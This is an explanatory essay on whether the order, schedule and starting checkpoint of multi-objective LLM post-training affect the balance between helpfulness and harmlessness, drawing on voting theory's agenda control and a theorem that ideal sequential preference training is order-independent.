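# Path dependence in multi-objective AI training: how order, schedule and starting point affect the balance among values

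## What does it mean for training order to settle a trade-off between values?

Developers want a large language model to be helpful, to avoid causing harm, and to be honest. They usually train it in stages, each with its own data and measure of success, and each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. Path dependence is the possibility that the route taken through training affects the final model. For example, two developers with the same data and aims who ran the stages in different orders might end up with models that weigh helpfulness against caution differently. Voting theorists study a related problem called agenda control, the power to affect a collective decision by choosing which options people vote on and in what order.

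### The model as a policy, and the stages that train it

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a chatbot, the state is the user's prompt and the action is the whole response. The network builds the response from tokens (words or fragments of words), and the response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. A model can therefore respond differently to the same prompt. For example, it might help in 70 out of 100 tries and decline in the other 30. Training changes these proportions.

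Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a main phase of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by smaller phases of selected mathematics, code and long documents. Together, these phases took about 47 of the 56 days spent training the larger model. Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, took the other nine.

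Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer supplies prompts with good example responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce those responses.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs: for one prompt, a response that a judge preferred and a response that the judge rejected. Training tries to make the following loss small:

−log σ( β · [ log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) ] )

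Here A is the preferred response, B the rejected one and π the policy in training. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model against which the stage measures changes. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the developer sets the constant β. The bracket measures how far the odds of A against B have moved from their value under the frozen copy. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, and the frozen copy gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. If the trained policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the odds are 4 to 1. The loss depends only on this growth in the odds, here a factor of about 2.7.

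In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a scorer rewards them. The scorer may be a program that checks mathematical answers or a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the current model writes several responses to one prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. What the model learns therefore depends on what it already tends to write. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives this as a reason why the order of training stages matters, because an earlier stage changes the data and supervision used in the next.

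Reward alone would let a model drift a long way from sensible text in pursuit of a high score. Developers therefore often add a penalty, and maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward r for responses y to prompts x. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two policies differ in the probabilities they assign to responses. A larger β keeps the model closer to its reference policy, while a smaller one lets it move further away to increase reward. Some developers omit the penalty. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Olmo 3 reasoning model was trained with a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty.

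When a reference policy does apply, it matters which copy of the model is used as the reference. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two objectives in turn (an objective is what one part of training rewards). They used the model produced by the first stage as the reference for the second. Training on the second objective therefore starts from the first-stage model, and β limits how far it moves from that model.

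Real recipes are more complicated than this outline, and developers have not settled on a single right order. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with SFT, then trained a reward model, then used reinforcement learning, a recipe that was standard around the launch of ChatGPT. DeepSeek trained R1 with a small amount of SFT, then a long run of reinforcement learning, then more SFT, and finally reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. By 2026, as Lambert describes, several developers were training separate specialist models and then using all of them to teach one final model.

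### Why objectives conflict

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. A helpful model answers, because most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, while a cautious model declines because a few want to make the gas. A brief warning without details partly serves both aims. If a helpfulness data set prefers the full answer and a harmlessness data set prefers the refusal, DPO on the first raises the odds of the full answer relative to the refusal, and DPO on the second lowers them.

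Such direct conflicts can be rare in the actual data. Bhandari and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences from Anthropic with one part on helpfulness and another on harmlessness. Fewer than 1% of the prompts overlapped, and no pair appeared with its label reversed, but the two objectives still interfered. The score was the share of held-out pairs on which training had shifted the odds towards the preferred response, with 50% as the baseline for an untouched model. After training on harmlessness alone, the model scored 38.1% on the helpfulness pairs, presumably because it had also learned to decline prompts that the annotators wanted answered.

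The names of objectives can also be misleading, because an experiment on "helpfulness" is an experiment on what one data set rewards. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), each objective is defined as whatever its reward model scores. "Humor" is the output of a humor classifier, which in practice rewards brief, casual replies over long expository ones. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained on harmlessness beat those trained on helpfulness on some helpfulness tests, specifically those that penalize replies which look helpful but are imprecise.

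### Weights and the Pareto front

The simplest way to handle two objectives is to train on both together and minimize a weighted sum of their losses, w₁L₁ + w₂L₂, with weights that add up to one. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard terms for judging the result. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it, which means that no objective can be improved without making another worse. The Pareto front is the set of all Pareto optimal models.

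Suppose three models score 90, 75 and 70 on helpfulness and 60, 80 and 75 on harmlessness. The second dominates the third because it scores higher on both, so nobody who cares about these two scores has a reason to want the third. Choosing between the first and the second depends on how much helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth. People who answer that differently will prefer different points on the front, and the training data do not contain the answer.

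Weights are an imperfect way to express such a view. Chen and colleagues point out that when two objectives pull the network's parameters in opposing directions, there may be no step that improves both, and a weighted sum then favors one at the other's expense even after careful tuning. But somebody has to write the weights down. A developer who trains for helpfulness first and harmlessness second sets no explicit weights between them, yet the model still ends up with some balance of the two. Order could settle a trade-off in the sense that it could determine this balance, as a weight would, without anyone having chosen it.

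Training order could also produce a model that is worse on both objectives. Any developer would want to fix this loss of quality, whatever their values, whereas a move along the Pareto front changes the model's values.

### Three levers on the route

Training is path dependent when the final model depends on the route training took as well as on the data and objectives. At one extreme, every route leads to the same behavior, which someone could predict from the data and objectives alone. At the other, small early differences persist or grow, and nobody can explain the finished model without knowing its history. Training processes probably vary in how path dependent they are, so a single verdict on machine learning as a whole would not mean much.

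The first thing developers can vary is the order of the objectives. The second is the schedule, which covers how long and how strongly they train each objective and how they mix the objectives over time. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that developers of real systems merge, interleave or repeat stages. Developers also arrive at schedules by trial and error. The Olmo 3 team, for example, ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, including four learning rates (step sizes) for SFT.

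The third factor is the starting checkpoint, the saved state of the model from which a training stage begins. For instance, SFT of Olmo 3's ordinary chat model began from a checkpoint of the reasoning model, not from the pretrained network. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) suggests that the starting checkpoint can matter a lot. In one of its experiments, the random seed of pretraining, which set both the initial weights and the order of the data, accounted for 89.9% of the variance in results after fine-tuning. Those results measured how well the models generalized, not their values.

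It is hard to change one part of training without changing others. For example, swapping two stages also changes the checkpoint each one starts from, and usually its reference policy. A fair comparison runs both orders from the same checkpoint, with the same data and settings.

### Telling an order effect from forgetting

An order effect is the difference between two models trained on the same objectives in different orders. To find one, a researcher trains a model in each order and measures the gap between them. That gap could be due to chance, so the researcher also compares it with the retraining floor, which is how much two models differ when only the random seed changes.

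*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) comes close to the full procedure. Han first trained the model to write short, plain Korean, then added a safety stage and a financial disclosure stage, in both orders. The KoBBQ test asks socially loaded questions whose context does not contain the answer, so the correct reply is "unknown". The model gave a stereotyped answer to 2.73% of these questions when safety came last and 7.56% when disclosure came last. The stricter of Han's two detectors found 89% of the required disclosure statements with safety last and 96% with disclosure last. Each objective did better on these measures when it was trained last, which looks like a move along the front.

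Han then retrained the safety stage with two more seeds. Across the three seeds, the rate of stereotyped answers varied by 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on which questions were counted. The 4.83-point gap between the two orders is 2.5 to 3.2 times that spread. This suggests that order matters, but three seeds are few, the reruns covered only one order, and each full sequence ran only once. Han concludes that the two orders produced clearly different models but does not claim that order caused the difference.

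Forgetting is a different quantity, which compares a single run before and after a stage. One kind is refusal erosion, in which a later training stage makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests. The two quantities can point in opposite directions, as the HH-RLHF runs of Bhandari and colleagues show. The figures are percentages on the scale described above, where 50 means no change from the original model.

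| Order of training | Harmlessness after stage 1 | Harmlessness at the end | Helpfulness after stage 1 | Helpfulness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 67.0 | 61.4 | 38.1 | 57.8 |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 41.1 | 59.7 | 66.1 | 55.4 |

Both runs show forgetting. Harmlessness lost 5.6 points when helpfulness training followed it, and helpfulness lost 10.7 when harmlessness training followed. But training an objective last did not always give it a higher final score. The run that trained harmlessness first finished 1.7 points higher on harmlessness and 2.4 points higher on helpfulness than the other run, so the order changed quality more than balance. Even that is doubtful, since the study used a single random seed and gaps this small could fall within the variation caused by retraining alone.

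### How researchers measure a model's values

Some researchers measure a model's values by asking for its opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to models at many points during post-training. Each model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. They averaged these probabilities over each topic and called the result the model's "value" on it. In a check of 100 cases, human judgment agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time. One weakness is that "neutral" can cover both a careful survey of two sides and a polite refusal to engage.

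Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, test what a language model gives up when two values conflict, which its opinions on separate topics do not directly show. In their scenario, someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately rates it at, say, one star out of five, and the language model picks one of eight phrases to say to the baker. They use a statistical model of polite speech to infer from many such choices how much weight the language model gives to informing the listener, to being kind, and to how the speaker comes across. This gets closer to measuring a trade-off than an opinion survey does, but only in a narrow setting. Murthy and colleagues caution that the method does not extend easily to open-ended conversation, and that other goals may describe language models better.

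The third common measure is how often the model refuses harmful requests. Researchers also need to measure how often it refuses harmless requests that look alarming, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones.

All of these depend on details of how they are measured. In Han's tests, the model after its safety stage chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when that was the first option and about 95% of the time when it was second or third. The same checkpoint met Han's preset pass mark of 93% under only two of ten arrangements of the options. Two reasonable statistics can also give opposite results for the same pair of checkpoints. On a second safety data set, Bhandari and colleagues found that harmlessness training roughly doubled the model's average margin in favor of the helpful response, but the model favored that response more than the original model did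 on only 57.4% of pairs, down from 67.3%.

The choice of denominator also affects the result. Han's safety stage cut stereotyped answers from about 17% to 7% of the ambiguous questions. But among the questions the model answered, the stereotyped share rose from 86% to 93%, because answers that went against the stereotype fell by a larger proportion. A comparison of two training orders should therefore use all the questions asked as the denominator. Otherwise, a change in how often the model answers can be mistaken for a change in which answers it prefers.

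## How does the order of votes decide a winner?

Voting theorists can hold everyone's preferences fixed and change only the order of the votes, and this often changes the winner. The smallest example has three voters and three options, and goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a late eighteenth-century French philosopher and mathematician.

### A cycle among three voters

Suppose three voters have to choose among options A, B and C. From best to worst, the first voter ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. The first and third voters prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A.

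Committees often choose among several options by what *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) calls amendment procedure. The group votes between the first two options on the agenda and drops the loser. The winner then meets the next option, and so on until one is left. With three options there are two votes and three possible agendas, because the order of the first two does not matter.

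| First vote | Survivor | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

Whichever option enters last wins, because the first vote always eliminates the one option that could have beaten it. A chair who knows the three rankings and wants C to win only has to introduce C last.

This is agenda control, which can apply to an agenda's content or its structure. Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, defines content as the options on the agenda and structure as the order in which the group examines them. The chair in this example controls only the order.

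The order of votes can decide the winner when majority preferences form a cycle, but cycles are rare in real elections. If three voters each pick one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 5.6%, produce a cycle. In simulations with 25 voters and random rankings, the share of cases where no option beats all the others rises from 8.4% with three candidates to 47.5% with ten. Random rankings are close to a worst case, though. A database of 189 ranked American elections from 2004 to 2022 contains only one cycle, from a 2021 Minneapolis city council race. Majorities there preferred Yusra Arab to Cam Gordon, Gordon to Robin Wonsley, and Wonsley to Arab.

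### Path independence

The economist Charles Plott studied the property that majority voting lacks here. Plott (1973) called it path independence and gave several sets of axioms for it. The idea applies to any choice rule, which is a rule that picks one or more options out of any finite set. Write C(S) for what the rule picks from the set S, and S ∪ T for all the options in S or T. The rule is path independent if, for every S and T,

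C(S ∪ T) = C( C(S) ∪ C(T) )

A group can choose from all the options at once, or it can split them into two batches, choose from each batch, and then choose among the survivors. Path independence means that both methods give the same result, however the options are split.

Majority voting fails this test in the three-voter example. If the group puts A and B in one batch and C in the other, A beats B but then loses to C. If it puts B and C in one batch and A in the other, B beats C but then loses to A. Declaring a three-way tie does not help, because the rule would then pick all three options from the full set but only C when it starts with A and B.

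Choosing the top option in a fixed ranking gives the same winner however the options are split into batches, provided the ranking is transitive (if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C). The best option overall is also the best in its own batch, so it survives the first round and wins the second. The same reasoning applies to choosing the option with the highest score, as long as each option's score is fixed and doesn't depend on what else is available.

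A group can avoid the effects of order without a complete ranking. For example, it can keep every Pareto optimal option, with members' preferences in place of training objectives. This rule is also path independent because any option it drops is dominated by one it keeps, so dividing the options into batches cannot change the final list. But the list may be long. In the three-voter cycle, at least one voter would object to replacing any option with another, so the rule keeps all three and doesn't choose a winner.

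Plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins, can pick an option that would lose to another in a head-to-head vote, even when there is no cycle. Suppose four of nine voters rank the options A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, B, A. A wins a single vote on all three with four first choices. But if the group first chooses between B and C, B wins 7–2 and then beats A 5–4.

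### From any policy to any other

With three options, an agenda setter can at most choose among those three. The range of possible outcomes is far wider when the options are points in a space, such as budgets with one dimension for spending on schools and another for spending on roads. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), the political scientist Richard McKelvey considered voters with Euclidean preferences, meaning that each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it. He showed that a chain of majority votes can lead from any point in the space to any other, with each new policy beating the one before. This holds whenever every policy can be beaten by some other policy, which is almost always the case in two or more dimensions.

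To see why, suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are voting on changes to the school and road budgets, in millions of dollars. Ana wants no change to either, or (0, 0). Ben wants 6 million more for schools, or (6, 0), and Cleo wants 6 million more for roads, or (0, 6). On a graph, these three ideal points form the corners of a triangle.

The setter can take one side of the triangle, say the line through Ben's and Cleo's ideals, and propose moving the current policy straight across it to a point just short of the policy's mirror image. The new point is slightly closer to the line than the old one, so it is also closer to every point on the line, including both ideals, and Ben and Cleo will vote for it. The setter can then do the same with another side and another pair of voters. The table shows four such votes, starting from a compromise at (2, 2).

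| Policy | Distance from Ana's ideal | Distance from Ben's ideal | Distance from Cleo's ideal | Who votes for it over the previous policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4.47 | 4.47 | starting point |
| (3.9, 3.9) | 5.52 | 4.43 | 4.43 | Ben and Cleo |
| (3.9, −3.8) | 5.45 | 4.34 | 10.55 | Ana and Ben |
| (9.7, 2) | 9.90 | 4.21 | 10.49 | Ben and Cleo |
| (−9.6, 2) | 9.81 | 15.73 | 10.40 | Ana and Cleo |

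A majority approved every step, yet the group ends up cutting schools by 9.6 million when nobody wanted a cut. All three voters are much further from their ideals than they were at the start, and all would vote to go back to (2, 2).

To reach a particular target, the setter has to know how far out to go. Miller (2014) explains this step in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* using the yolk, a circle that marks the rough center of the voters. It is the smallest circle that touches every median line, which is a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. With three voters, the yolk is the circle that fits exactly inside the triangle, and here its radius r is about 1.76 million. A policy beats any other policy that is more than 2r further from the yolk's center. So the setter leads the group outwards, vote by vote, until the current policy is more than 2r further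 out than the target, and then proposes the target. The policy (−9.6, 2) is about 11.4 from the center, so any policy within about 7.8 of the center could win the next vote.

This holds even if voters don't measure distance in a straight line. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, assumed only that each voter has continuous preferences and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Under these conditions, majority votes can lead from almost any point to almost any other, so binary agendas can reach even policies that are worse for everyone than some alternative.

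Norman Schofield proved a related theorem in 1978, which people often confuse with McKelvey's. Schofield assumed that preferences are smooth enough to differentiate and asked when a policy can move along a continuous path on which later policies beat earlier ones. This requirement is stricter, and the steps in the table don't meet it because each one jumps over a mirror. Miller points out that a policy moving continuously loses its majority when it reaches the mirror, because the two voters who supported the move gain nothing by going further. In two dimensions this keeps the policy essentially within the Pareto set, which in the example is the triangle. The difference between jumps and small steps also matters when comparing voting with training, which changes a model gradually.

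### Deciding linked questions one at a time

Groups often vote on a series of questions whose answers constrain one another, rather than picking one winner from a list. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) describes a group that votes on propositions one by one. If its earlier decisions imply an answer to the next question, the group adopts that answer even if the majority disagrees. List calls this the priority-to-the-past rule. It fits a court that follows precedent, or a government that would lose credibility by breaking a commitment.

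In one of List's examples, a government of three members considers raising spending on education, health care and defense. Each member supports a different pair of increases, so each increase has a 2–1 majority. All three members oppose a tax rise but agree that the government cannot pay for all three increases without one.

Suppose the members vote on taxes in January and unanimously reject the rise. They approve more money for education in February and for health care in March, but in April they cannot approve more for defense, even though a majority favors it. If the same members, with the same views, vote on spending first, they approve all three increases and are then committed to a tax rise that they all oppose.

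Coming early helps a proposal here, whereas coming last helped in the three-voter cycle, because the two procedures handle conflict differently. Under amendment procedure, a new proposal can replace the current winner, while the priority-to-the-past rule keeps whatever the group has already accepted. List also mentions the opposite rule, priority to the present, under which the group accepts the new proposition and revises its earlier decisions to fit. Predicting which proposals benefit therefore requires knowing how the procedure handles conflict as well as the order of votes.

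List proves that one order can lead to accepting a proposition and another to accepting its negation if and only if some of the initial verdicts imply the proposition and others imply its negation. The same condition applies to a single person. Someone might be inclined to believe that young people should be free to plan their own lives, that this freedom rules out compulsory national service, that national service reduces crime, and that reducing crime would justify compulsory service. This person will reject compulsory service if they consider the claims about freedom first, but accept it if they start with the claims about crime.

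An individual can avoid the problem by holding consistent views, but a group can face it even when every member does so. All three members of the government hold consistent views, yet their majority verdicts contradict one another. List shows that other ways of combining votes do not fix this in general. If a method treats all members equally, accepts any consistent set of individual views, and always reaches a decision on every proposition, its outcome will depend on the order of votes for some combinations of views, though in many cases order will make no difference.

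Members can still have an incentive to manipulate the vote when the order is fixed in advance. Suppose the government always votes on spending first. The member who supports education and health care but not defense can see that honest voting will lead to a tax rise. This member can defeat the education increase by voting against it, and so avoid the tax rise. List shows more generally that the conditions that make outcomes depend on order can also give people a reason to misstate their views.

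### A vote at a flying club

Michael Levine and Charles Plott tested whether agendas have this power over real people. They belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on the size and makeup of its aircraft fleet, and they had their own preferences about the result. Levine and Plott (1975) set out a theory of how an agenda influences a decision, applied it to the club's vote, and ran several series of experiments. The second of their two articles on this work, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978), concluded that within a range of circumstances it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They wrote that they did not yet know the limits of that range or the exact principles behind the influence.

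A made-up version of the fleet decision shows why those principles are hard to identify. Suppose nine members are choosing between a small fleet, a large fleet of fast planes and a large fleet of cheap planes. Four members rank them small, fast, cheap; three rank them fast, small, cheap; and two rank them cheap, small, fast. The small fleet would beat the fast one 6–3 and the cheap one 7–2, so it would win any series of votes between individual fleets.

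The chair instead opens with the question "large or small?" If members vote for the side that includes their favorite, large wins 5–4. The fast fleet then beats the cheap one 7–2, even though two thirds of the club's members prefer the small fleet to the fast one. But if members vote against the side that includes their last choice, all nine vote for the small fleet. The effect of this agenda depends on how members vote between groups of options, which can't be determined from their rankings alone.

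### What limits an agenda setter

An option that beats every other option in a two-way vote is a Condorcet winner. It wins under every order if the group votes between individual options and people vote for the one they prefer, because no other option can beat it. The small fleet was a Condorcet winner, but it was no longer guaranteed to win once the chair grouped the options.

Single-peaked preferences, a common pattern, guarantee that a Condorcet winner exists. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie on a line, such as from low to high spending, and each voter has an ideal point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of such voters, the median voter's ideal point beats every other option. Miller shows that majority preference is then transitive, so there are no cycles to exploit. The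 three voters in the first example cannot fit this pattern, because nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle of three options last, and each of A, B and C is somebody's last choice.

In two dimensions this protection mostly disappears. With an odd number of voters who have Euclidean preferences, an unbeaten policy normally exists only if one voter's ideal point is at the center and the others form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it, which is unlikely among real voters.

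Voters can also protect themselves by looking ahead. In the agenda that begins with A against B and ends with C, everyone can work out that C will beat A in the final vote but lose to B. A first vote for A is therefore a vote for C. The first voter, whose favorite is A and whose last choice is C, should vote for B, which then wins both rounds. If all three voters reason this way, the agenda that ends with A produces C and the agenda that ends with B produces A. Coming last is now a disadvantage, but a chair who expects voters to look ahead can still get any of the three options by choosing a different agenda.

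Foresight limits the setter more when the list of options is long. Feld and colleagues describe a 1984 result by Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast based on covering. Option A covers option B if A beats B and also beats everything that B beats. When the setter has to announce the whole agenda in advance and voters look ahead, the outcome can never be an option that the status quo covers. In the three-voter cycle, no option covers another, so the chair keeps full control. In the budget example, (2, 2) covers (−9.6, 2) because all three voters prefer it. Farsighted voters who had seen the full agenda would not have ended up at (−9.6, 2).

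The uncovered set consists of the options that no other option covers. Miller reports that it lies within 4r of the center of the yolk, and that theoretical models of electoral competition, strategic voting and open agendas all lead to outcomes inside it. But voters can look ahead only if they know which proposals are coming. If a setter reveals proposals one at a time, each against the current winner, voters can do little but vote for whichever of the two they prefer.

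Procedure can also restrict the agenda setter. Anglo-American parliaments normally vote on the status quo last. Whatever survives the earlier votes must then beat it, so no ordering of those votes can produce a policy that a majority likes less than the status quo.

Even a setter who faces none of these restrictions needs time and precise knowledge. Each vote can move the policy at most 2r further from the center. If the yolk is small, moving the policy far out takes many votes, and the proposals have to swing back and forth across the space. Feld and colleagues also note that McKelvey's theorem assumes that the setter knows everyone's preferences and that people will vote for a barely noticeable improvement. In the budget example, the first proposal brought Ben and Cleo only about 0.04 million closer to their ideals. If they had ignored so small a gain, the chain would have stopped there.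 The theorem proves that a path exists, but a real committee might never follow it.

### Choosing the options instead of their order

Nearly all of these limits concern the order of votes. A setter can still control the content of a proposal when order has no effect. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies a setter who puts one budget to a single referendum, so there are no votes to reorder.

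Suppose the median voter wants a budget of 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the referendum fails, the budget falls back to 40. The median voter prefers anything between 40 and 160 to that, and so does a majority. A setter who wants to spend as much as possible can therefore ask for just under 160 and win. If the fallback were 70, the highest winning budget would be just under 130. A worse fallback gives the setter more power, even though preferences are single-peaked and a budget of 100 would beat every alternative if voters were allowed to vote on it.

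If a group's collective ranking is transitive, an agenda setter cannot change the winner by reordering the votes, but can still do so by choosing which options are voted on. If the group ranks A above B and B above C, A wins in any order because it beats both other options. But if the setter leaves A off the agenda, B wins. Vannucci makes the same distinction between manipulating the sequence of choices and manipulating the content of the agenda.

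A chair can change the winner by adding an option as well as by removing one. In the plurality example with nine voters, B beats A 5–4 when they are the only two options. A chair who favors A can add C, which draws two first choices away from B and lets A win, even though C has no chance. To rule out this kind of interference, the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, any method that meets this condition, respects unanimous preferences and always gives a transitive ranking must follow one person's ranking.

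Vannucci argues that what a group must give up to resist agenda manipulation depends on when people state their preferences. Suppose everyone submits a ranking of all admissible options together with a proposal for which should go on the agenda. On Vannucci's assumptions about what people want, many methods that treat people equally can then resist manipulation, although they sometimes end in a stalemate. If the group instead sets the agenda before asking for preferences, resisting manipulation is closely tied to Arrow's condition. Combined with a very weak requirement that the method respond to more than one person, that condition leaves only a method that declares every option tied. In both versions, a separate procedure has already decided which options are admissible.

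## When should training order make no difference?

In the committee examples, order mattered because each vote permanently eliminated an option. A training stage usually makes some responses more likely and others less likely without eliminating any. Under ideal conditions, this difference is enough to make the order of the stages irrelevant.

### Multiplying in any order

Consider a reinforcement learning stage that maximizes average reward minus a KL penalty, E[ r ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). If training finds the exact maximum, the resulting policy for each prompt is

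π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where y is a response and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and put the result back into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is at its best when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of voting theory applied to AI training, use the same formula.

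The stage therefore multiplies the probability of each response y by exp(r(y)/β), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. Suppose a second stage, with reward r₂ and penalty weight β₂, uses the first-stage model as its reference policy. It multiplies the probabilities again, by exp(r₂(y)/β₂), and rescales them. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, swapping the stages gives the same final model.

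Suppose the original model responds to the earlier question about household cleaners with a full answer with probability 0.5, a brief warning with probability 0.3 and a refusal with probability 0.2. A helpfulness stage doubles the weight of the full answer, and a harmlessness stage triples the weight of the brief warning.

| Training so far | Full answer | Brief warning | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
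| None | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Helpfulness | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.476 | 0.429 | 0.095 |
| Harmlessness | 0.313 | 0.563 | 0.125 |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.476 | 0.429 | 0.095 |

The two models differ a lot halfway through and not at all at the end.

The developer can still change the balance through the schedule. Running the helpfulness stage twice multiplies the weight of the full answer by four and raises its final probability to 0.645. Halving β in that stage has the same effect, because it squares the factor. In this ideal case, the strengths of the stages set the balance as explicit weights would, and their order has no effect.

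### A theorem for preference training

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, prove a similar result for training on preference pairs. They wanted to measure how much each source of data contributes to a model, which normally means training a model on every combination of sources, or 511 models for nine sources. If each source contributes a fixed factor, nine models are enough, because the factors can be multiplied afterwards.

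Their theorem covers DPO and related methods, including identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses a different loss on the same kind of pairs. Write f(x, y) = log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) for the change in the log-probability of response y to prompt x. The loss for source i is then the average, over its pairs, of

g( β · [ f(x, y⁺) − f(x, y⁻) ] )

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. For DPO, g(t) is −log σ(t), and for IPO it is (t − ½)². The reference policy appears only inside f. Whatever model the stage starts from, the best change f is therefore the same, apart from a constant for each prompt that disappears when the probabilities are rescaled. Call it f*ᵢ.

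Proposition 3.1 of the paper follows from this. If a model trains on a set of sources S one after another, each time using the latest model as the reference, the final policy is

π_S(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( Σ_{i∈S} f*ᵢ(x, y) ) / Z_S(x)

where π₀ is the original model. The proof adds one stage at a time. Before any training, the sum is empty and the formula gives π₀. If the formula holds after some number of stages, the next stage multiplies each probability by exp(f*ᵢ) for its own source, which adds one term to the sum. The final sum contains the same terms in any order.

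The proof assumes that every response keeps a nonzero probability. It also assumes what Tamine and colleagues call an exact and identifiable optimum, and exactness and identifiability are both hard to meet.

The loss must have a finite minimum. DPO's loss has none when the data always favor the same response in a pair, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows. This is common, since many data sets have only one verdict per pair. IPO avoids the problem by using a fixed target for the gap.

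The best change must also be unique, apart from the constant for each prompt. This is a strong requirement, because a data set does not determine the best change for prompts it does not contain. For example, the two halves of HH-RLHF share almost no prompts. When harmlessness training changes how a model answers a prompt from the helpfulness half, the change comes from how the network generalizes, which the theorem does not cover.

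Finally, for order to make no difference, every stage must reach its minimum. Real runs stop after a limited number of steps, and a network cannot adjust each response independently, because the same parameters produce all of them. Errors can also carry over between stages. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes how noise in one round of DPO enters the next round's objective and can grow when developers repeat DPO with the latest model as the reference.

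### Changing the reference, or losing a response

The result depends on each stage using the previous stage's model as its reference. If the second stage instead uses the original model as its reference and reaches its exact optimum, the final probabilities are the original ones times the second stage's factor, and the first stage has no effect on them.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies references between these extremes. Each reference mixes the current and original models and is proportional to π_current^α · π_original^(1−α), where α lies between 0 and 1. The paper analyzes repeated rounds of training on one set of preferences, but the same formula can describe training on two different objectives. Mixing the models this way raises the first stage's factor to the power α and leaves the second stage's factor unchanged. The table applies this to the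 example above.

| Reference for the second stage | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | Harmlessness, then helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage model (α = 1) | Full answer 0.48, warning 0.43 | Full answer 0.48, warning 0.43 |
| Halfway mixture (α = 0.5) | Full answer 0.39, warning 0.50 | Full answer 0.58, warning 0.30 |
| Original model (α = 0) | Full answer 0.31, warning 0.56 | Full answer 0.67, warning 0.20 |

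When α is below 1, training order weights the objectives, because the last one counts in full and the earlier one is discounted. A developer who keeps the original model as the reference throughout could set this weight without noticing. In practice, a short second stage would stop well before it erased the effect of the first.

Order also matters if a response disappears along the way. Suppose the reference is again the latest model, but the model permanently stops sampling any response whose probability is below 0.25 after a stage. If helpfulness comes first, the warning falls to 0.20 and the refusal to 0.13, so both disappear. The harmlessness stage then has no warning left to triple, and the model always gives the full answer. If harmlessness comes first, only the refusal disappears, and the model ends with the full answer at about 0.53 and the warning at 0.47.

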